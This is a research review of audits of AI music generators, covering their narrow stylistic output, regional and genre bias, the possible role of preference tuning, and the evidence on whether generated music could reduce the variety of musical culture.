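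All three models produced less varied music than the human recordings, and ACE-Step's average distance was a little over half the human one. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because the human recordings used for this measure, from Song Describer, include songs with vocals, and the models' clips have none. Each model's figure also includes the clips from the empty prompt. Keating and colleagues are troubled that ACE-Step, the newest of the three, follows prompts most closely and varies least, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

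The figures for silence vary more from model to model. The human recordings in this comparison come from MTG-Jamendo. MusicGen's clips almost never contain silence, at a rate 24 times lower than the human one, and their shorter length can hardly explain the difference. The typical pause lasts about 1.9 seconds in human recordings, 0.4 in ACE-Step's clips and 3.7 in DiffRhythm's (the average silence divided by the share of clips that have any). ACE-Step therefore leaves short gaps slightly more often than people do, but rarely long ones.

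Loudness variation had a narrower spread in the output of all three models than in human music, for every kind of prompt. Some human tracks vary in loudness more than any generated clip, except for clips that MusicGen made from the empty prompt. The models matched the human spread in tempo, and MusicGen's tempo distribution was even flatter than the human one. The tempo result is weak because of the problems with the tempo measure described earlier.

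The models also overuse common keys, especially C and G major, and ACE-Step hardly uses some keys, whatever the prompt. Human musicians favour convenient keys too, so the models exaggerate an existing preference. A low sampling temperature, strong guidance and preference tuning can each cause this exaggeration, so the pattern does not show which is responsible.

Every model produces clips with very few instruments more than 2.5 times as often as they occur in human recordings, and two of the models also produce fewer clips with many instruments than human recordings contain. Piano, drums and bass guitar take up a larger share than in human music. An audio-language model, Music Flamingo, identified the instruments in both the generated clips and the human recordings. Using the same model for both makes the comparison fairer, but it could still miss more instruments in generated sound than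 in human recordings.

The models are narrow in different ways. Synthesizers and electric guitars are common in the output of DiffRhythm and MusicGen but rare in ACE-Step's. ACE-Step and MusicGen also spread notes more evenly over the twelve pitch classes than human musicians do, while DiffRhythm comes close to the human pattern. Someone who used all three would hear a wider range of music than someone who used only one.

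### How much the prompt matters

Keating and colleagues conclude that the choice of model affects the output more than the kind of prompt does. For each musical feature, they measured how much the output changed between two kinds of prompt given to the same model, and between two models given the same kind of prompt. The median change between kinds of prompt was typically 24% of the median change between models, or 36% when they included the empty prompt. The largest changes were closer in size, at 78% without the empty prompt and 95% with it, so an unusual kind of prompt can matter almost as much as a different model.

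Models that follow their prompts could still produce this result. Suppose that two kinds of prompt each ask for slow piano half the time and fast guitar the other half. A model that followed every prompt exactly would produce the same mixture for both, and the audit would find no difference between them. Three of the five kinds of prompt draw on the same vocabulary, so their results should be similar even if each clip fits its prompt well.

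The 64 short requests are a better test because they name only four instruments. Keating and colleagues found about as many clips with electric guitar for these requests as for the more varied prompts, and about as many in G major. Few people would mention G major in a prompt, but the share of electric guitar should have changed, whether or not it was one of the four instruments. The models seem to default to certain musical features. Finding out how far a careful user can steer them would require checking each clip against its own prompt.

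### Songs for artists in 79 countries

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) audited four commercial systems between April and August 2025: Suno v4, Udio v1.5 Allegro, Mureka v6 and Riffusion's FUZZ 0.8. The researchers selected about 9,300 artists from 79 countries, using Wikipedia and MusicBrainz, an open database of recordings. Gemini, Google's language model, turned each artist's profile into a description of style and wrote new lyrics. One Turkish band's description listed Turkish folk, Sufi music, arabesque and Anatolian rock, with male vocals and satirical lyrics. The four systems generated 73,792 tracks, about two per artist from each system. The researchers published these as GlobalDISCO, with links to about 93,000 real recordings by the same artists.

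They then measured how far the generated tracks were from the real ones in each country. These are the average kernel audio distances for four regions, using one of their three embedding networks:

| Region | Mureka | Suno | Udio | Riffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 8.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Southern Asia | 15.7 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Northern Africa | 14.7 | 12.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
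| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15.5 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Of the 13 regions in the study, Northern America had the smallest kernel audio distance between generated and real music for every system except Udio, whose distance was smallest for Western Europe (5.0). The distance for sub-Saharan Africa was 1.7 to 3 times the distance for Northern America. FAD shows a similar pattern. The smallest countries have only about 19 tracks per system, but kernel audio distance doesn't have FAD's small-sample bias, so the regional gap is probably real.

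The reason for the gap is less certain. When a musician's Wikipedia article is short, Gemini has little information to draw on, and when its description is vague, the generator falls back on common styles. If African and South Asian musicians more often have short articles, some of the gap comes from the prompts, but the audit did not test this.

Most regional genres also scored worse than popular ones, though Southern hip hop and K-pop, which have large audiences worldwide, did almost as well as mainstream styles. Soukous, a dance music from Central Africa, did badly, and so did Australian pub rock.

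For the six regional genres with the worst scores, the researchers also compared the generated tracks with real pop and rock. In five of the six, Mureka's tracks were closer to pop and rock than to real music of the intended genre. Suno's opera and ghazal, a form of sung poetry popular in South Asia, were both closer to real pop than to real music of their own genres. All four systems received the same descriptions, so the wording cannot explain why Mureka and Suno lean towards the mainstream more than the other two.

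These six genres are the worst cases, though. The researchers chose them because the generated tracks were far from the real ones, which makes it more likely that some other genre would be closer. They also published individual tracks that listeners confirmed were nearer to a mainstream style than to the original artist. These tracks show that people can hear the effect, but not how often it happens, because the researchers picked them to illustrate it.

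A ghazal that resembles pop has drifted from its reference. If many genres drift towards pop, across-prompt diversity should fall as well, and the Mureka results suggest that it does. Solak and colleagues did not measure diversity directly, but their collection has about two tracks from each system for the same description, which would allow a simple test of within-prompt diversity.

The audited versions are no longer current. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno released v6 in September 2026 and will retire its earlier models. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent comparison that includes Suno V5.5, Mureka V8 and Google's Lyria 3 Pro. It scores the quality of 500 songs in eight genres and five languages but does not measure their variety.

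### Which of these systems had preference tuning

The answer is less clear than one might expect:

| Audited version | Preference tuning |
|---|---|
| MusicGen Large | Almost certainly none |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | None on human preferences; one part tuned on internal rewards |
| DiffRhythm 1.2 | Not mentioned in its release notes; present in later versions |
| Suno v4 | Unclear; present in later versions |
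| Udio v1.5 Allegro, Mureka v6, Riffusion FUZZ 0.8 | Not established |

None of these systems is confirmed to have been tuned on human preferences, so the audits cannot show what such tuning does, though they are the best evidence of what the systems produce.

Cideron and colleagues present MusicRL (2024) as the first music generator fine-tuned on human feedback, which implies that MusicGen (2023) was not fine-tuned this way.

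ACE-Step 1.5 uses a language model to plan the song and a diffusion model to render the sound. According to the model card by Gong and colleagues, the released planners were trained with reinforcement learning, but the released renderers were not. The planner's reward came from inside the model and favoured specific descriptions, so it should make the music less uniform if it affects variety at all.

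The developers narrowed the training data before that stage. Gong and colleagues first trained the renderer on about 20 million samples, then fine-tuned it on two million that their reward models had scored highly. They say this last step shifted the objective from diversity to closer control. In their model card, they rate the base renderer's diversity as "High" and the fine-tuned version's as "Medium", although neither had gone through reinforcement learning. ACE-Step gives the same two ratings for a larger pair of models.

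These ratings are labels without published measurements, but they fit the results for the language model Olmo 3, where the imitation stage removed most of the variety. They also show how hard it is to separate the causes. Choosing real recordings with a reward model and then imitating them resembles expert iteration and could narrow the output similarly, though it is not preference tuning in the usual sense.

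The fast version of the renderer then went through adversarial distillation, which uses a discriminator to cut noise removal from 50 steps to eight. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn against confusing adversarial post-training with preference optimization, since only preference optimization needs ratings or a reward model. The card lists the fast version's diversity as "Medium" too, so any further loss was too small to change the label.

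The release notes for DiffRhythm 1.2 (Ning, Chen and colleagues, *DiffRhythm*) mention richer instrumentation and fewer repetitions, but not preference tuning. Two months later, *DiffRhythm+* (2025) added DPO on pairs chosen mainly with SongEval, the predictor that tends to favour pop. *DiffRhythm 2* (2025) used preferences for musicality, style, lyrics and sound quality. Its developers found that optimizing sound quality could make songs match the requested style less closely, the kind of trade-off that would make polished music more generic. The audit did not include DiffRhythm+ or DiffRhythm 2.

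### Suno and the average listener

In Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025), an interview from a few months before the GlobalDISCO audit, Shulman described users' choices between songs as a way to "eventually steer" the models towards human preferences. That could mean Suno had not yet started or had only begun. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Suno’s Mikey Shulman*, he was explicit that Suno gathers preference data, uses it to align its models with what users like, and feeds it back through reinforcement learning.

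Even before preference tuning, a Suno model may reflect earlier preferences. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* lists users' content, information about their activity and synthetic data among the sources of its training data. Axios reports that Suno trained v6 on licensed music and user data, and carried over what it had learned about preferences from earlier models. If the user data includes songs made by tuned models, the next base model learns to imitate the results of tuning. Keating and colleagues cite findings that models trained on their predecessors' output lose the rarer kinds of material, so training on these songs could reduce variety even if Suno stopped tuning on preferences.

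Suno now offers two versions of its main model. *Introducing v6* describes the standard version as reliable and consistently polished, and the other, v6-wild, as "less predictable and more varied". The newsletter Product -1 reports that v6-wild is less tuned towards average preference. According to the newsletter, Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, explained that the model had overfitted to what people enjoy on average, which pulled its output towards pop.

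The paraphrase is second-hand, but if it is accurate, a leading developer has observed in its own product the averaging effect that the theory predicts. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner and BMG* quotes Brody directly on a milder point, that musicians are often not looking for the model's "single best output". That is a reason to sell a more varied model, regardless of what made the standard one less varied.

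### Other causes of narrow output

MusicGen is a useful control because preference tuning almost certainly did not affect its output. Its clips are still less varied than human recordings, favour common keys and almost never fall silent, so other causes are enough to make a generator's output narrow. Tuning may still add to the narrowing in systems that use it. Comparing the three open models cannot show whether it does, because they also differ in training data, design and clip length.

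The most obvious explanation is the training data. A model trained on thousands of pop songs for every soukous recording will probably imitate pop better. The success of K-pop and southern hip hop fits this explanation, since both are easy to find online. Opera and pub rock fit it less well. Opera has a long recorded history, and there is plenty of recorded Australian music, yet both genres are among the difficult ones. Only someone with access to the training data could tell whether the developers still collected few such recordings or whether tuning to listeners' preferences shifted the output away from them.

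The training data probably doesn't explain everything about MusicGen either. The empty prompt produced clips with more variation in loudness than any other prompt did, so the model had learned that range from its training music and lost it when given a request. Guidance could be responsible, because an empty prompt leaves little or no difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt for guidance to exaggerate. The extra variation could also come from failed clips, such as music that fades out halfway.

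The captions on training recordings determine what music a prompt can elicit. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who Gets Heard?* that datasets divide Western dance music into fine categories such as melodic house but group very different traditions under "world" or "ethnic". The datasets also rarely record where the music comes from, who performed it or on what occasion. If a collection contains many ghazals but labels them all "world music", a model trained on it might be able to sing a ghazal, but the word "ghazal" in a prompt would not elicit one.

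Automatic captions could make this worse. Gong and colleagues had Gemini describe five million samples, trained their own captioning model on the results, and used it to describe 27 million. They then discarded recordings that matched their captions poorly. This filter removes errors, but it could also remove music the captioning model does not recognize. They aimed to cover more than 2,000 styles but do not report which kinds of music the filter removed.

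Mehta and colleagues base their argument partly on interviews with musicians and researchers, and they do not measure how much each problem contributes. They note that MIDI, the standard digital format for notes, assumes Western tuning and regular metre, which mainly affects systems that generate notes rather than audio. Shulman similarly says that Suno trains its models on sound alone because a model limited to twelve tones could never produce any others, and that users have made microtonal music with Suno. But Suno's ghazals in the audit were closer to pop than to real ghazals, so a system that can produce a sound may still not produce it when someone asks for the style.

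Audio compression is another possible cause. ACE-Step's renderer works on a representation with 1,920 times fewer time steps than the original sound, and a network trained mostly on common instruments may reconstruct unusual ones less well. An easy test, which requires no generated music, is to compress and reconstruct real recordings and check whether soukous loses more than pop. If it does not, compression cannot explain the gap between them.

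Guidance and other sampling settings can narrow the output of any of these models, tuned or not, and developers choose these settings by preference. Li and colleagues tried seven combinations of guidance strengths, kept the three with the highest predicted production quality, and asked five listeners to choose between them. They used the combination that received 51% of the choices for their controlled comparisons. The predicted scores and the listeners' preferences shaped how the model sounded without changing its weights, so researchers who looked only for a tuning stage would miss their influence.

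Finally, many users never write the full prompt that the music model receives. Suno uses language models to turn a request for a 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip into lyrics and a longer list of style cues. If these models expand "a sad folk song" into nearly the same cues every time, ten songs may sound alike even though the music model could have made ten distinct ones. Mehta and colleagues also criticize interfaces that suggest tags such as "cinematic" and "relaxing", because users who pick from a short menu will make similar requests.

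### An experiment that would separate the causes

The audits compare systems that differ in many ways besides preference tuning. To isolate its effect, a developer would save the same model after each stage of training and give every version the same prompts, with the same starting noise where the design allows it. The prompts would have to include regional genres, and each version would need to generate several clips per prompt. The developer would then measure diversity with an embedding that was not used in the reward. To catch differences the embedding might miss, the developer would also compare simple features such as key and loudness, and run a listening test in which people compare whole sets of clips.

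The experiment would also need a control for additional training, such as a copy of the model that goes through the same number of updates with random rewards. If that copy lost as much variety as the tuned one, the cause would be the training procedure rather than the preferences.

Guidance should vary too, because its effect depends on tuning. Suppose that a base model puts strings in 60% of its folk songs, that tuning doubles the odds of strings, and that guidance at a strength of 3 cubes them:

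| Version | Strings, no guidance | Effective styles, no guidance | Strings, with guidance | Effective styles, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 1.96 | 77% | 1.71 |
| Tuned model | 75% | 1.75 | 96% | 1.17 |

Tuning removes about 0.2 effective styles without guidance and 0.54 with it. Because the same tuning reduces variety much more under strong guidance, no single figure describes how much of the sameness it causes. Tests without guidance could make tuning look harmless even if users of the finished system would notice a large loss of variety.

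Among published audio studies, the DRAGON experiments come closest to measuring how preference tuning affects variety in a widely used music generator, but Bai and colleagues used a research model and made only one clip per prompt. Wang and colleagues tuned ACE-Step, which is widely used, but did not measure variety. The Olmo 3 study, which measured variety after every training stage, has the best design to copy, although it concerns text.

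Some of the material for a better test is already public. Anyone can compare ACE-Step 1.5's base and fine-tuned renderers to replace the developers' "High" and "Medium" ratings with measurements. The model card also lists a reinforcement-learning version of the fast renderer as yet to be released. That version would extend the comparison to tuning on internal rewards. MAAP's *DiffRhythm2 MixGRPO LoRA* provides saved versions from a reinforcement-learning run on DiffRhythm 2. These are small sets of additional weights that a user can switch on or off. The run had a negative result. Because DiffRhythm 2 had already gone through preference tuning, the comparison could show only the effect of a further round.

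Only Suno and other commercial developers can compare their models before and after tuning. Outsiders could give the standard v6 and v6-wild the same prompts, several times each, and measure how much more the outputs vary in one than in the other. The two versions may differ in more than their tuning, but the result would show how much of the standard model's sameness Suno can remove.

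## Whether music generators could flatten musical culture

The audits found that several widely used generators have narrow defaults. For those defaults to make a culture's music less varied, people would have to accept them instead of steering the generator, the tracks would have to reach listeners, and listeners and musicians would have to adapt to what they hear. If developers then trained new models on the resulting music, the next generators would start out narrower and the process would repeat. Musicians can also pick up stylistic habits from working with a generator, whether or not anyone streams the tracks it makes.

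### A hundred styles

Suppose that human music is spread evenly over 100 styles and that a generator covers only ten of them, also evenly. If half of all tracks come from the generator, each of its ten styles makes up 5.5% of the music and each of the other 90 makes up 0.5%. The effective number of styles, calculated as in the Vendi score, falls from 100 to about 53. The result depends heavily on the generator's share:

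| Generator's share of the music | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.96 |
| 3% | 99.6 |
| 10% | 96 |
| 20% | 88 |
| 50% | 53 |

At small shares, the loss grows roughly with the square of the share. Raising the share from 1% to 3% makes the loss more than eight times as large, though still less than half a style.

In this example, people make as much music in the 90 neglected styles as before, so no style disappears. Listeners can still find these styles by searching, but those who play whatever comes next will hear them half as often.

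The loss of diversity also depends on whether generators favour the same styles. If five generators together supplied half the music and each covered a different ten styles, 88 effective styles would remain instead of 53.

The best-known evidence that models resemble one another comes from text. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. They asked 25 of these for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Music generators may overlap less, since the three audited open models favoured different instruments, but they could become more alike if developers settled on the same reward model.

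### What people ask for

*Data‑Driven Analysis of Text‑Conditioning in AI‑Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of users. It analyses the prompts, style tags and lyrics of 101,953 songs that 60,342 people made with Suno and Udio between May and October 2024.

The requests vary a great deal. The study's 2025 preprint counts 35,746 different tags, 80.7% of which appear only once. These figures overstate the variety of styles, because many tags are long descriptions that nobody else would phrase the same way. Only 1,193 tags appear at least ten times.

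Most people who published songs on Suno also seem to have done more than type a short request. Suno stores a description when it writes the lyrics and tags itself, and only a quarter of the Suno songs have one. The rest presumably came from the custom mode, where users enter lyrics and style directly. Some of those users probably pasted in lyrics from a chatbot, since one group of songs contains lines such as a chatbot's refusal to answer.

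Udio sometimes made a request less specific before the music model received it. Users named 703 different real artists in their requests for 1,000 of the 20,519 Udio songs. The most frequent, the rapper XXXTentacion, came up only 26 times. Udio replaced each name with general tags, perhaps to avoid copyright claims. J. S. Bach became "classical music, baroque music", which would describe Vivaldi equally well.

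The lyrics are more conventional. Among the instructions users can add in square brackets, "verse" appears 88,270 times, "chorus" 65,342 and "bridge" 22,491. If ten folk songs from Suno share the same layout, that layout may come from the lyrics, whether a person or a language model wrote them. Love is the most common theme, but others include coffee, capybaras, birthdays and rent.

This evidence goes against the idea that users simply accept whatever the generator produces. But Casini and colleagues analysed text, not audio, so they cannot show whether varied requests led to varied music. They also saw only songs that users chose to publish. Some users published several attempts at the same song, and the researchers suspect that most unpublished songs are further attempts of this kind.

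### Uploads and plays

Generated tracks now make up a large part of the new music that streaming services receive. Deezer, a French service with its own detector, reported nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day in October 2026. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that this was more than half of all deliveries on peak days. The share was 44% in April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge*, and about 39% in January, according to Chaoszine.

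Few people play these tracks. They get between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, generated by bots or other tricks to collect royalties. At that rate of fraud, genuine listening would be only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Apple Music vice president Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were entirely AI-made, but that they got less than 0.5% of listening (AppleInsider, *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*).

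Deezer's uploads resemble the case in which the generator supplies half the music and 53 effective styles remain, but plays on both services resemble the case in which it supplies 1% and almost nothing changes. Plays are a better measure of what people hear, because a track that only bots play doesn't affect anyone's taste.

New uploads also compete with all existing recordings. In Québec, songs more than five years old received half of all on-demand streams in 2025, and songs from the previous 18 months received 28%, according to the Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Growth of music streaming slows*. Even if generated songs took half of the streams that go to recent songs, they would get only 14% of all streams, which would leave 93 effective styles in the example.

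The low share of plays may not last, however, because it partly reflects the services' decisions to limit recommendations of generated tracks. Deezer keeps tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Spotify has removed more than 50 million AI and spam tracks from its recommendations in a year, according to McNeal (2026) in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, and by default it doesn't recommend music by AI personas. Barmack writes in *Apple Music’s Big AI Test* that the platforms are betting that listening may not stay this low. A service that recommended generated tracks freely would be a better test of demand.

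The figures also leave out the many tracks that are only partly generated. SubmitHub, a company that connects musicians with playlist curators, ran its own detector on more than a million releases from July 2026 and classed 23.2% as fully generated and another 15.3% as generated audio that people had modified (Ross, 2026, *AI detected in 40% of music released in July, study reveals*). Casini and colleagues note that generated music also plays in advertisements, restaurants and gyms, where the audience does not choose it. Most generated songs probably never reach a streaming service. Chaoszine, citing Billboard, reports that Suno generates seven million songs a day, nearly 80 times the number of generated tracks that Deezer receives from all sources. Many people may listen mainly to songs they made themselves, which streaming statistics do not cover.

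### Falling approval

Listeners have become less favourable towards generated music. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), the research company Luminate found that net interest in music made with AI fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. A negative figure means that more people are uncomfortable with such music than comfortable with it. The decline was especially sharp among young listeners. About a third of respondents were indifferent.

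A year later, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that 54% expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic music to streaming services and 67% thought it could reduce creativity. Both figures had risen three percentage points since 2025. The share of streaming users who would try fully generated music out of curiosity fell five points but was still 61%. Opinions differed widely between countries. In Brazil, 61% saw AI as a potentially valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% overall. Deezer has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its detector to other companies.

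Listeners' expectation that AI music will be generic is not evidence that it is, because they often judge the technology instead of the sound. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), many of the participants' comments did not mention the songs' qualities, and one person objected that such music "undermines and abuses artists". The singer SZA made a more specific complaint, describing the Black music coming out of AI as "weird, stereotypical struggle music". This is one musician's impression, but researchers could measure this kind of narrowing by comparing generated and human songs in the same genre.

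Disapproval limits the spread of generated music only if people recognize it. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully generated tracks. But nearly 57% of the roughly 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October had at least one fully generated track in their libraries. The two figures come from different groups of people, and one track in a library of hundreds hardly changes what someone hears.

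Deezer's 2025 survey included a blind test with two generated songs and one real one, and 97% of people failed it. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, someone guessing at random on each song would have passed one time in eight, or 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of people passed, which suggests that the songs misled them, perhaps because they expected more of the songs to be real.

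Generated songs can also find an audience when people know they were generated. Xania Monet, an openly artificial singer, has appeared on the Billboard charts. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes Monet's lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into songs.

### When musicians adapt

Human musicians who use AI could narrow music much more than generated tracks do. In a 2024 survey cited by Casini and colleagues, 35% of members of GEMA and SACEM, the German and French collecting societies, had used AI in their work, as had 51% of members under 35.

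As an extreme case, suppose generated tracks get 1% of listening, but 35% of human music moves into the same ten styles because its makers rely on the generator's suggestions. The effective number of styles would fall to about 70, while streaming services would still report almost no listening to AI music. Actual use is surely less damaging, because the survey counts anyone who has used AI, even if only to master a recording or clean up a vocal, which need not affect the style.

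Musicians disagree about how much these tools influence them. One musician quoted in *The use of artificial intelligence in music creation* (2025) feared that depending on the automatic drummer in the recording program Logic would make them a "slave" to its output, even with every control available. The same work cites researchers who think musicians can keep control of the musical idea while a model proposes melodies and chords.

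A 2024 experiment with writers shows how both views could be correct. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from the language model GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with GPT-4's ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories were more similar to one another than the unaided ones. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, even though it made the stories less varied as a group. The same could happen with songwriters, though perhaps less strongly, because a suggested chord shapes a song less than a plot idea shapes a very short story, and songwriters work longer and revise.

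There is even less evidence about listeners. Mehta and colleagues argue that people who hear mostly homogenized music develop narrower preferences, and that students who learn from it may take it for the authentic tradition. This is plausible, but Mehta and colleagues do not measure anyone's taste. To test it, researchers would have to follow listeners over months and compare those who hear a lot of generated music with those who hear little.

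### Training on generated music

A model trained on earlier models' output can lose variety by chance or by selection. Chance matters mainly for small training sets. If one song in 10,000 belongs to a certain style, about 37% of training sets of 10,000 songs will contain no examples of it, and a model trained on one of those sets can't learn it. A training set of 20 million songs would contain about 2,000 examples, so chance alone would almost never remove the style.

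Selection can narrow a model no matter how large the collection is. Suppose that half of a generator's folk songs are string ballads, and that users are twice as likely to keep a ballad as any other folk song. If each new model learns only from the songs that users kept, ballads make up 67% of its folk songs after one round and 94% after four. If half of every training set is instead human music in which ballads are still 50% of the folk songs, the share rises more slowly and settles at about 64%.

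The calculation assumes that each model reproduces its training set exactly and that users' preferences never change. It suggests that adding human music limits the narrowing but does not prevent it. Suno trained v6 on licensed music as well as user data, so the case with added human music is closer to its situation, although the proportions are not public. Developers who scrape music from streaming services could also use detectors to exclude generated tracks, as long as the detectors work.

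Evidence on what happens without human input comes from images. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) used an image generator to make a picture from a prompt, a second model to describe the picture, and the generator again to make a new picture from the description. They ran 100 prompts, chosen to be as different as possible, for 100 rounds each at seven temperatures. In one run, a prompt about a prime minister reading strategy documents led to pictures of people in a library and finally of a luxurious red room.

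The 700 runs converged on a few stock scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. A higher temperature made the changes between rounds larger but did not prevent this convergence. All 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models converged in a similar way. The choice of describing model accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, and the choice of image generator for 0.2%.

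Hintze and colleagues' count of 12 dominant motifs is approximate. It comes from a clustering program, and some clusters are broad, such as one for domestic scenes and food. When the researchers analysed each temperature separately, the program found 14 to 20 clusters. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that in a few runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes jumped to a different stock scene after several hundred. Hintze attributes most of the effect to the training images, because people tend to photograph the same things.

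Hintze and colleagues did not train any models in their study, although Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) presents it as a partial answer to what happens when AI starts training on its own output. The loss came from repeatedly passing content through descriptions. Similarly, in experiments that go back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, participants who reproduced a story from memory, one after another, gradually made it simpler and more familiar. Content seems to narrow when either people or models pass it along a closed chain, but a musical culture is not closed, because musicians keep adding to it.

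The closest parallel in music is captioning. ACE-Step's developers trained their generator on captions written by another model, and these captions may leave out whatever makes a recording unusual. Developers could combine the image loop with retraining by generating music from such captions, captioning the results automatically and training on them again. No one seems to have tried this with music.

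### The case for more variety

Generators could also widen musical culture. If the generated half of the music in the example went into 100 new styles instead of ten old ones, the effective number of styles would double to 200. Researchers who build live music systems often hope for something like this. *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (2026), a review of systems that perform with people, found that the most often mentioned effect on music or society was the invention of new forms, aesthetics or ways of performing. It appeared in 65 works, or 71% of those considered, while only two mentioned misrepresenting a musical tradition. Much of this probably reflects the designers' aims, and the count does not measure how many new forms found an audience.

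Cheap tools also let more people make music. Suno's co-founder Mikey Shulman has said that more than 100 million people have used it, according to Chaoszine. Many of them could not have recorded a song before, and a song for a friend's birthday adds to musical life even if its chords are ordinary. But more people making music does not guarantee more variety. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) cites critics who call the democratization of music a false promise and trace homogenized output to mostly Western training data. Solak and colleagues found that Suno can give a ghazal singer pop, in which case the singer can use the tool but not to make music in the ghazal tradition. The range of lyric languages is somewhat more encouraging. Less than half of the Suno songs that Casini and colleagues collected had English lyrics, although the languages were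 not represented in proportion to their numbers of speakers.

Listeners could work against sameness by wanting generators tuned to their own tastes. Musicians could too, since an unusual song stands out when most songs sound alike. Suno's decision to sell a less predictable version of its model suggests that some users will pay for variety. But an unusual song benefits only if people come across it, which is harder when tens of thousands of generated tracks arrive every day.

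Popular music was already changing before generators existed, so a narrowing trend today would not have to come from AI. Casini and colleagues cite studies that found American song lyrics became simpler over six decades, measured by how far a computer can compress them, and that lyrics became simpler in vocabulary and structure over five decades. These studies concern repetition within songs rather than variety between songs.

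A 2015 study by Matthias Mauch and colleagues found no steady decline in variety between songs on the US charts from 1960 to 2010. Variety reached a low point around 1986, when drum machines and synthesizers were spreading, then recovered as hip-hop entered the charts. This suggests that musicians can move past a period of sameness that coincides with a new technology. But the recovery is only limited reassurance about generators, because drum machines did not learn from the records people made with them.

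### Evidence that would decide the question

People who expect generators to flatten musical culture would have to show that the music people listen to has become less varied since generators spread, and by more than earlier trends would predict. Upload counts alone would not show this. The decline should also be larger where generated music is more common, for example larger in background music than in concert programmes. A study could compare the songs musicians wrote before and after adopting a generator, with musicians who never adopted one as a control.

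Even a clear decline in diversity would not show that preference tuning caused it, because a generator trained only by imitation can also produce music with little variety. Suno could test this by randomly assigning new users to v6 or v6-wild and comparing the songs they publish. If the songs from v6 were more alike, the difference between the versions would have affected what people release, even though users make different requests and can reject songs. Suno would still have to confirm that the versions differ only in their tuning.

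People who doubt that generators will flatten music can point to the low share of plays that fully generated tracks receive. But they would have to show that this share stays low when services recommend generated tracks on the same terms as other music. They would also have to show that musicians who use generators write music as varied as that of musicians who don't, because the share of plays doesn't measure how generators influence musicians. The stronger claim, that generators widen musical culture, would require evidence of new styles that other musicians adopt and that people choose to hear even when they didn't make the songs themselves.
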